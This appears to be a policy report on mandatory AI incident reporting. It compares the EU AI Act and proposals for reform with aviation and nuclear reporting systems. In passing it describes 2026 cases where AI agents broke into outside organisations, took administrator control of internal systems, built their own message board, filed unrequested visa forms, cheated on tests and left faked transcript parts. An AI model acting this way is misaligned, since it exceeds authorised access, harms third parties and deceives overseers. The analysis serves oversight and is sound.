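Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers events that lead to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

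Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside all four categories of serious incident. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable and that future ones may not be. Harm to property looks like the most promising ground for requiring a report, though a court would have to decide whether copied data and a week of repairs amount to serious harm.

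OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. It had good reason to, however the Act's definition is read, because it had signed the Code of Practice, which expects a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to a Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Anthropic's incident, announced on 31 July, was a separate one in which its models broke into three organisations during testing (Fortune). The Commission has tried to make reporting easier, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

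The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), two days before its power to investigate and fine began. By late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). In October Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

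Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

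Any case would be difficult because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, although legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. Such a case would concern risk management rather than failure to report, so it might not clarify what "serious incident" means.

### Proposals for a wider duty

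GovAI, a research organisation in AI governance, published seven recommendations in September. The 2026 incidents give an idea of what each might have changed.

| GovAI's recommendation | A 2026 case where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI's alert of 27 June |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach and the visa forms |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | The narrow scope of METR's work at OpenAI |
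| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know for four days after its announcement |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Missing and faked parts of the transcripts |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI's month of silence over Medicare |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Agents were back online three days after the 5 July discovery |

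Better attribution is the least discussed of the seven and may be among the most useful. If Hugging Face had been able to tell that the agents were OpenAI's, it could have called OpenAI directly instead of waiting for OpenAI to find the breach in its own logs. Other victims may never detect an intrusion, so attribution can't replace monitoring by the developer.

A voluntary, confidential reporting line suits a near miss that only one engineer knows about, but OpenAI's security staff had already investigated the June alert and made a decision. The company therefore had something to report, and officials could later have checked whether it did.

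Under current laws, a developer must report an event that caused no harm only if it involved deception and also showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) object that often nobody can know this without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. They would instead require a report when the information is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, security failures and signs of advanced ability in a dangerous field would all qualify. The first report would be short, so the duty could cover many events, and the narrow categories in today's laws could determine which ones need a longer report.

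They are right about the order of events, but their test is too easy to evade. A company that has watched its agents cheat for months can say that one more case surprised nobody. A better trigger would depend on facts that engineers can read in a log. For example, it could require a developer to report whenever an agent, without instructions, acts on a person or system outside the company or takes administrator-level control of a system inside it. The first part would cover all five incidents in the table, and the second would cover what OpenAI found on 5 July. With a 72-hour deadline, that report would have been due on 8 July.

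OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it lobbied against in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are in training or evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so the request may also protect OpenAI's lead. It is still a good idea, because slow detection accounts for much of the delay in the 2026 cases. But monitoring alone informs only the company. If California had adopted OpenAI's proposal without changing the definition of an incident, OpenAI would probably have noticed the Hugging Face breach sooner but still would not have had to report it.

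### Reasons to keep the trigger narrow

Cost is the weakest objection to a wider reporting duty if the first report is only a short notice, but investigations are expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing in six days and still covered only part of the case, so requiring an independent inquiry into every uninstructed action would be a poor use of money. Reports can also take engineers away from an emergency, so Arnold and Llerena would allow a bare notice at first, with the details to follow once the incident is over.

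The volume of reports is a more serious problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations, and models often cheat on tests. If every attempt had to be reported, a single company could send an office more reports than it could handle. Counting causes instead of agents would partly solve this. One report should cover all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and one should cover 20 visa applications that a model filed for the same reason.

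A wide duty could also discourage companies from checking their logs, because others may use the findings against them. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what engineers knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. California did sue OpenAI over the breach in November. OpenAI's monitoring proposal would help if the state combined it with a wider duty to report, because a company could no longer keep its incident count low by not checking.

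Developers could also report minor events in batches. The visa forms could have gone into a quarterly list, since the State Department processed none of them and its systems were never compromised. The police tip would need faster notice, because officers might have acted on it.

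## Aviation: compulsory accident reports and confidential reports of close calls

In American civil aviation, different bodies handle accidents and close calls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country. It is independent of the regulator, as its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Pilots can report close calls in confidence to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the safety rules and punishes violations, runs neither system.

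A crash is almost impossible to hide, and investigators can work from the wreckage and the flight recorders. But often the only people who know about a close call are those who made the mistake, and they may not report it if they expect a penalty.

### Accident investigations and their deadlines

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, sets deadlines for accident reports. The country in charge of an investigation must send a preliminary report to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, within 30 days. ICAO lets the country keep this report confidential. The country must publish the final report as soon as it can, and within 12 months if possible. If the report takes longer, the investigators must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

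Countries usually miss the 12-month target. IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, found that only 31 of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022, about one in seven, had produced a public report within a year. Many had produced none. *Driving Safety* (IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA), a paper that airlines, manufacturers and pilots submitted to ICAO, reports that 57 percent of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a final report by July 2025. A year earlier, IFALPA, the pilots' federation, had put the share at 52 percent.

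Some accident reports are late because the country lacks money or trained investigators, or because the investigators answer to the ministry or regulator whose mistakes they may need to expose. Searle (2025), in *Timely Accident Reports Strengthen Aviation Safety*, suspects that politics also plays a part. But some delays are reasonable. After Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers needed nearly two years to find the wreckage. The investigators published three preliminary reports before they finished in 2012.

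The 30-day report is the easier part to copy for AI, because it only has to include what investigators know so far. OpenAI took only slightly longer than 30 days to publish its full account of the Hugging Face break-in. But it wrote the account itself and helped choose the outside investigators' questions, which is control an airline doesn't have over a crash investigation.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

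On 1 December 1974, bad weather forced TWA Flight 514 to divert from Washington National Airport to Dulles. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 nautical miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. The chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby part of the approach, but the captain decided it did not apply. The aircraft hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

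The NTSB's crash report, which the FAA (2022) keeps online, describes a nearly identical mistake six weeks earlier. A crew from another airline had descended to 1,800 feet in the same area, landed safely, and realised the error only when they reviewed the chart. They told their employer through its new anonymous reporting scheme. The airline showed the chart to several other pilots, who all read it correctly, and decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It contacted the Dulles control tower and sent a reminder to its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

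Accounts differ on what the airline, United, told the FAA. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, says in AOPA's *Secret is safe* that United did tell the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information. The crash report mentions only the call to the tower. However, it says that the US Air Force and TWA had warned the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach", and it lists the agency's failure to act among the causes. Although a shared reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, it could not have made the FAA act on the warnings it already had.

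### Why the FAA gave the job to NASA

Witnesses told the crash investigators that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in the spring of 1975 and, according to Connell, received no reports in the first six months.

Pilots had reason to be wary of promises of immunity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, and so few reports then came in that it ended the scheme. This is some of the better evidence that immunity matters, because the promise changed while the agency and the subject stayed the same.

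The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. NASA already had researchers studying human error in flight, and it had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. To win over pilots' and aircraft owners' groups, the FAA agreed to keep airlines' names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. In its first quarter the system received 1,464 reports and sent 130 alerts about possible hazards. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) counts 108 replies to these alerts, 70 of which said that somebody was taking action.

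At first, one report gave immunity to everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this. He said the immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. One airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Defenders replied that in a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978, NASA had a report on file for only 175. Under a compromise, immunity would cover only people who filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation. The FAA now counts only violations from the previous five years.

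### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, online or on paper. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received fewer than usual, 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 percent of those, other civilian pilots 16 percent and flight attendants 15 percent. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent about 3 percent.

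According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can act, such as an airport or the FAA. They combine reports about the same event and sometimes phone the reporter for details. In 1979 they tried to call about 16 percent of reporters and reached about 70 percent of those.

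Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. After analyzing the report, NASA date-stamps the strip and sends it back without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report. NASA can therefore contact the reporter with questions during the analysis, but cannot be forced to reveal the name later. Only about 7 percent of reports end up in the public database, according to AOPA.

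The returned strip also serves as the pilot's proof of having reported. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule if it learns of the violation from another source. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified
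- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

Suppose a pilot accidentally flies below the assigned altitude on 1 March and a controller notices. If the pilot files a report by 11 March, the FAA can record the violation but will not suspend the licence. If the pilot makes another mistake two years later, a report will no longer prevent a penalty.

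Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the NTSB, with names attached, and tells the FAA about both. Without this rule, a smuggler or the pilot in a fatal crash could use a NASA form to keep evidence from investigators.

### Whether it makes flying safer

The system has helped to remove specific hazards. Eisenbraun describes a case near Las Vegas in which a controller told a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night, over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. This was much the same danger as the one that destroyed Flight 514, but this time the FAA learned of it without a fatal crash.

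The effect on accidents overall is much harder to show. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Flying has become safer for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and there is no comparable country without such a system to use as a baseline. When an advisory committee asked in 1979 whether the system had improved safety, the industry named real benefits, but the FAA's answers were mostly negative. The two were in a dispute over immunity at the time, so neither was neutral.

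The number of reports cannot show how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to send them. The yearly total fell by 39 percent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Controllers sent 44.5 percent of the early reports but only 3 percent in February 2026, probably because many now use a separate FAA programme, not because they make far fewer mistakes. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers a smaller scheme, found that monthly reports had fallen from 210 to 146 in half a year, but could not determine whether members were flying more safely or reporting less.

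Sometimes nobody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington National Airport. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there. An investigator told the board that several reporting systems had recorded thousands of these encounters, but that the FAA mostly reviewed them one by one to see whether somebody had broken a rule. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the investigator also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* recounts that, after one helicopter came within 200 feet of an airplane,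 a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither until after the crash.

NASA can send an alert but cannot make anyone fix the hazard. An AI reporting line could improve on this by requiring whoever receives an alert to reply within, say, 30 days and explain any decision not to act. Somebody would also have to search the reports for patterns. Independence mattered too, because it let the NTSB blame the FAA in public. An AI investigator inside the Commerce Department would find it much harder to conclude that the department had ignored warnings.

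### Europe's compulsory reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and people in several other occupations to report many close calls that an American pilot could leave unreported. They have 72 hours to report any occurrence that appears on an official list, usually to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* explains that the duty covers events that endangered an aircraft or people, or would endanger them if not corrected. People can report other safety concerns voluntarily.

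The regulation also protects reporters. Those who handle a report must keep the reporter's identity confidential and may use the report only for safety purposes. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. The European Commission reviewed the system after five years and found that authorities were receiving more reports, and more complete ones. It also found difficulties with "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes. Convincing reporters that their employers will not punish them is much harder than banning the punishment by law.

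Compulsory reporting probably works better for pilots than it would for an AI engineer working alone, because a pilot who stays silent knows that the co-pilot, a controller or a flight recorder may reveal the event anyway. An AI developer's logs could also reveal unreported incidents, but only if somebody reads them.

Europe's official list of reportable events would be worth copying, because a pilot can check it without judging how dangerous an event was. The duty on individuals to report would be worth copying too. If the law had required OpenAI's staff to report the agents' message board within 72 hours, the warning would have been less likely to get lost inside the company.

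### Removing names when there are few developers

Anonymity would be much harder to maintain for an AI company than for a pilot, whom NASA can hide among many thousands of others. Suppose an AI reporting line covers ten developers, and one of them runs 60 percent of all agents. If incidents are proportional to use, a reader who always guesses that company will be right 60 percent of the time without reading any details. The details will often identify the company. For example, most people who followed the news in 2026 would recognise the company in an anonymous report about agents that had built their own message board.

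Hiding the engineer's identity from the employer is harder still. In aviation, the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the airport are usually separate organisations, so a reporting line can alert the manufacturer without the airline learning that one of its pilots has complained. A frontier developer often builds the model, runs the agent and employs the engineer who reports the problem. In that case, the reporting line can't alert the company that can fix the problem without the engineer's employer learning that somebody has reported it.

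The reporting line can still protect the source by publishing the lesson without the details of the incident. For example, the failed login by the invented model Larch could lead to a warning about passwords in shared folders, which could have been based on a report from any developer. The line could hold back a fuller account until at least two other developers had reported something similar, and then describe the cases together. But a strange and important event at a single company might then never be described in full.

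Leaving out the model's name, as NASA's database once left out the make of aircraft, would do more harm in AI than in aviation. If the fault lies in one model, its customers need to know that they are using it. It would be better to name the model when customers are in danger, even if this exposes the company, and to rely on the law to protect the engineer who reports the fault from dismissal.

The American waiver would also need changes. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. A waiver of fines could benefit the company, but a developer running tens of thousands of agents could hardly meet the condition of five years without a violation. It would be fairer to protect a company's first prompt report of a problem and withhold protection if the same problem recurred because the company had not fixed it. As in aviation, the waiver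 should not cover serious harm.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would support such a system. The companies compete fiercely and already share little technical information. Their staff have almost no unions, and none comparable to the one that made the FAA give up control of the reports in 1975, so lawmakers would have to write the protections in from the start.

NASA's reporting system may suit the businesses that use AI better than the companies that build it. Thousands of businesses run agents on the same few models, much as many airlines fly the same types of aircraft. If an engineer at a bank reports that an agent made a payment without permission, readers are unlikely to guess which bank, and every other business using that model can learn from the report. The developer can also receive the alert without learning which customer's employee sent it.

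## Nuclear power: material thresholds, event notices and shared lessons

Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear plant owners more than airlines in some ways. Both industries have only a few companies with huge installations, and an accident at one company can turn the public against the whole industry. Parts of the nuclear system might therefore suit AI better than NASA's confidential reporting forms. International inspectors measure nuclear material against fixed thresholds, American plant operators phone their regulator within hours of certain events, and an industry institute inspects its members and shares lessons among them.

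### Weighing plutonium and counting compute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Much of its work resembles an audit:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. If inspectors then find 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have measured badly, or someone may have stolen it.

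The IAEA judges losses of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which it defines as roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. The IAEA (2022) aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium.

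Plutonium and compute are both inputs that officials can measure before anyone builds anything dangerous. An inspector can weigh plutonium, take a sample and seal the container, but once a training run ends, the amount of compute it used has to be reconstructed from logs and invoices. An audit of plutonium also reveals a theft because some of the material is missing, whereas checking that a model's weights are still in place would not reveal that someone had copied them.

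Weighing also has limits. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals. An inspector of frontier AI would similarly need more than one kind of evidence.

The IAEA set these quantities by 1980 and still uses them, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If that compute halved every year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP within five years to cover the same capability.

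Even the nuclear figures depend on assumptions about the bomb-maker's skill. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The NRDC, an American environmental group, argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* for dividing the IAEA's figures for weapons-usable plutonium and uranium by about eight, to about 1 kg and 3 kg respectively.

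A weakness of the 20 percent enrichment line is that someone can start with uranium just below it and enrich it further. A stock of 375 kg of uranium at just under 20 percent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. Enriching it to 93 percent would produce about 80 kg of highly enriched uranium, nearly three significant quantities. AI compute thresholds have the same weakness, because someone can start with a model below the threshold and improve it.

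Money is one reason the IAEA's figures have not changed. Moore explains that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is already short of funds. An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by publishing both the amount of compute it considers dangerous and the amount it can afford to examine, so that lawmakers could at least see the gap.

AI law could also copy how the IAEA uses thresholds. Countries under full safeguards must declare amounts of nuclear material much smaller than a significant quantity, and that threshold mainly affects how closely and how often inspectors check. A compute threshold, by contrast, usually determines whether duties apply at all. Twig, the invented model trained on Larch's outputs, is below the threshold, so the European duties don't apply to it. Under a graded scheme, its developer might have to submit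 a short declaration instead of a full safety assessment.

### The telephone call and the written report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires plants to report some events before anyone has had time to explain them, because it may need to act immediately to protect people or may need accurate facts when the public is worried. Plants report by telephone to an officer at NRC headquarters. The table follows the rule in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and gives a rough AI counterpart for each event.

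| Deadline | Event at a reactor | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after declaring an emergency | The plant declares any of its emergency classes | Agents are attacking outside systems and the developer can't stop them |
| 1 hour | Staff depart from the plant's operating limits to deal with an emergency | Staff bypass a security control to stop an agent |
| 4 hours | The operating limits require a shutdown, or the protection system trips a running reactor unexpectedly | The developer halts a test because an agent has broken a safety limit |
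| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have disabled a safety function | An agent takes administrator-level control of an internal system |
| 60 days | A written report follows for most of these events | A full account of causes and repairs |

Few of these events injure anyone. A plant must report a fault that could have stopped it from shutting down the reactor safely, even if nobody needed to shut it down that day. It need not report the failure of a single part if a backup was ready to do the job. That seems a good way to separate near misses from trivia. A similar rule for AI should cover Larch's failed login, since no backup was in place and the login failed only because the password happened to have expired.

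During a reportable event, the plant's operator must also report any "plant behavior that is not understood". This duty would suit AI even better, since engineers often can't explain why an agent did something. But it should apply only during events that are already reportable, as it does at reactors, or developers would have to file reports constantly.

The written report gives the cause, the sequence of events, any similar events at the plant and the planned repairs. NRC's *Production and utilization facilities; domestic licensing* explains that engineers use these reports to study trends and find precursors, smaller events that could lead to an accident. Plants originally had 30 days to write them. The NRC extended this to 60 days in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), a revision that aimed to cut paperwork about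 events that mattered little for safety.

The NRC puts most notices and written reports online. In October 2025 a worker at Palisades, a Michigan plant preparing to restart, fell into the water-filled cavity above the reactor and swallowed some of the water. Staff cleaned off most of the contamination, but instruments still detected 300 counts per minute in the worker's hair. The worker left the site for medical attention that afternoon. The plant reported this under a rule that requires notice within eight hours when a contaminated person is taken to hospital. The notice was a few sentences long and did not name the worker.

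*Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026) recounts that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, asked the NRC in 2018 to abolish all event notices except those for emergencies. In February 2026 the agency stopped citing plants for breaking five of the notice rules, including the one that covered the Palisades accident. The pause was to last until 23 November or until new rules replaced them. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed changes to the non-emergency requirements.

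Companies told the agency that they learned little from the notices. According to NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), they learned mainly from written reports, inspection reports and an industry database, because a quick notice rarely contains enough detail to act on. That is probably true for engineers, but NRC staff warned that dropping notices could make events less visible to the public. Three kinds of notice, including those under the hospital rule, are not followed by a written report. Without the notice, there might have been no official public account of the Palisades fall.

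The nuclear deadlines would be harder to copy than the list of events. The eight-hour nuclear deadline is much shorter than New York's 72-hour deadline for AI incidents. Operators staff a reactor's control room day and night, so they usually know at once when the reactor trips. AI developers have sometimes taken weeks to notice what their agents did, so cutting the deadline from days to hours would achieve little for now.

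### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. Cooling water was escaping, but the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure, went up. The operators took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. They closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

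In *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014), Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, defended the operators at Three Mile Island, who had faced the same problem. A short new instruction not to cut the pumps because of the pressurizer level alone could have corrected that training.

That instruction never reached the operators. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that clearer instructions were needed. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had asked for them 13 months before the accident. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, also pressed the issue, and Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* recounts that he finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

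On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater while running near full power. A relief valve stuck open, and when the water level in the pressurizer rose, the operators cut back the emergency pumps. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

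The NRC investigated the Davis-Besse event, but nobody turned the investigation into advice for other plants, so a duty to report the event to the regulator would not have helped. An AI incident office could fail in the same way, even if every developer reported on time. For each serious report, the law should require a named official to decide whether other developers need a warning and, if not, to record why.

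### An institute that grades its members in private

Nine months after the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to collect event reports, work out their lessons and make sure that members apply them. Companies told the NRC that they relied more on sources such as INPO's database than on the quick notices.

INPO also sends teams to evaluate each plant, typically about every two years. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, who can tell whether a manager's explanation makes sense. The plant's chief executive receives the report and a grade, but the public sees neither. Chief executives learn at industry meetings how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer.

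Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) attributes much of INPO's influence to the companies' fear that another accident anywhere would damage them all. Rees also shows the limits of this pressure. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Private criticism seems to have worked much better once a regulator had shown it would act.

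Plants became far more reliable after INPO began work. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and operators gained experience. There is no group of American plants outside INPO for comparison, and output is only a rough guide to safety.

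INPO and the NRC have also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the 1977 warning, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressure. The damage had grown for years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had found it.

Critics object that people who live near a plant can't learn its INPO grade, and one advocacy group fought in court for years to obtain INPO's reports. Secrecy also makes it hard for researchers to check whether a good grade predicts safe operation. INPO's defenders answer that plant staff speak more freely when their comments stay confidential. This defence is reasonable, largely because the NRC also assesses every operating plant and publishes the results online, so INPO's confidential reports add to public oversight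 rather than replace it.

AI companies could set up their own version of INPO, but they have weaker reasons to be frank with each other than utilities did. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping another plant, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that could charge a careless member more. The auditors promised under the White House accord might put some outside pressure on the companies, but the companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings. An AI version of INPO would be worth having only if the public also received independent reports.

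### What governments owe each other

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The radiation came from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 km away, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, after Swedish officials started asking questions.

By September countries had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A government must give notice "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, when an accident may release radioactive material across a border and could affect another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by details such as the likely cause and the weather. Each country names a contact point, and the IAEA's contact point must be reachable at all hours. The treaty sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to give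 notice.

The planned AI incident channel between the United States and China still has no public definition of an incident and no named Chinese contact. The two countries could fill both gaps without revealing how their models work. A reasonable trigger for using the channel would be an agent that has escaped its operator's control and may be acting on systems in the other country.

Such a treaty would still depend on domestic reporting. A neighbouring country can detect fallout with its own instruments, as Sweden did, but may not be able to tell whose agent has entered its computers. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, the US government could not have warned Australia, because OpenAI had not told it about the breach.

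An emergency notice also does little to help engineers prevent the next accident. The IAEA has other reporting systems for that purpose, and Wei and Heim note that it runs separate ones for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. Countries sharing lessons about AI might similarly want to separate incidents during training from those involving agents that customers are using.

### Sites, inspectors and normal operation

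A company needs a licence to run a reactor at a particular site, and the NRC stations resident inspectors at operating plants. The inspectors can walk into the control room and ask what happened. AI developers need no licence to train a model, their agents can run in many data centres, and no government inspector works permanently in their offices.

Resident inspectors affect how much of the nuclear system AI regulators can safely borrow. If the NRC drops an eight-hour notice, a resident inspector may still hear about the event the same day. Even so, Pham reports that in 2021 the commissioners told their staff not to shift the work of gathering and checking information from the companies to these inspectors, and to stop the rule change if it would leave the agency too poorly informed. An AI office would lose more by dropping a notice, because it often has no other way to learn of the event.

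Reactor operators also have a detailed idea of normal operation. Each plant has written limits for conditions such as pressure and temperature, and engineers have analysed a set of accidents that it must withstand. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the choice of these accidents determines which equipment needs the strictest treatment. Operators can therefore recognise when a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition", which they must report within eight hours if it significantly degrades safety.

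That knowledge took decades to build, and the NRC says that parts of it fit new reactor designs poorly. AI developers have much less knowledge of this kind. They may not know what an agent normally does over a week of unsupervised work, and the next model may behave differently. But they can write down, before an agent starts, which systems it may enter, whose passwords it may use and how long it may run without a person checking. If Larch's developer had done this, the attempted login in May would have breached a written limit, whether or not the password worked.

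## Commercial confidentiality and how much each tool must reveal

A frontier developer can call almost any record of its work confidential, including the written limits on its agents. Some records contain trade secrets, such as training methods, which are valuable because rivals don't have them. Others are security hazards, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works. Others are only embarrassing, such as a warning that managers ignored.

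Companies need to keep trade secrets from rivals, but not from regulators. These secrets usually lose value as the technology advances, so delaying publication may protect them enough. Companies also need to keep information about security hazards from attackers, but they should tell a rival about a jailbreak that also works on the rival's model. Some hazardous information, such as help with making a weapon, may never become safe to publish. Avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold information from people at risk.

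Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all safety-relevant information: malicious actors could use some of it, and some of it, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. A company might also withhold information because it is embarrassing, and is unlikely to admit this, so someone outside the company has to check that embarrassment isn't the real reason.

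### What a compute figure gives away

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model, publishes only its total training compute, 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a rival can work out that the run took about 208 million chip-hours and cost about $420 million. To guess the model's size, the rival also needs r, the number of training tokens per parameter. If nearly all the compute went into pre-training, then

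parameters ≈ √(compute ÷ 6r)

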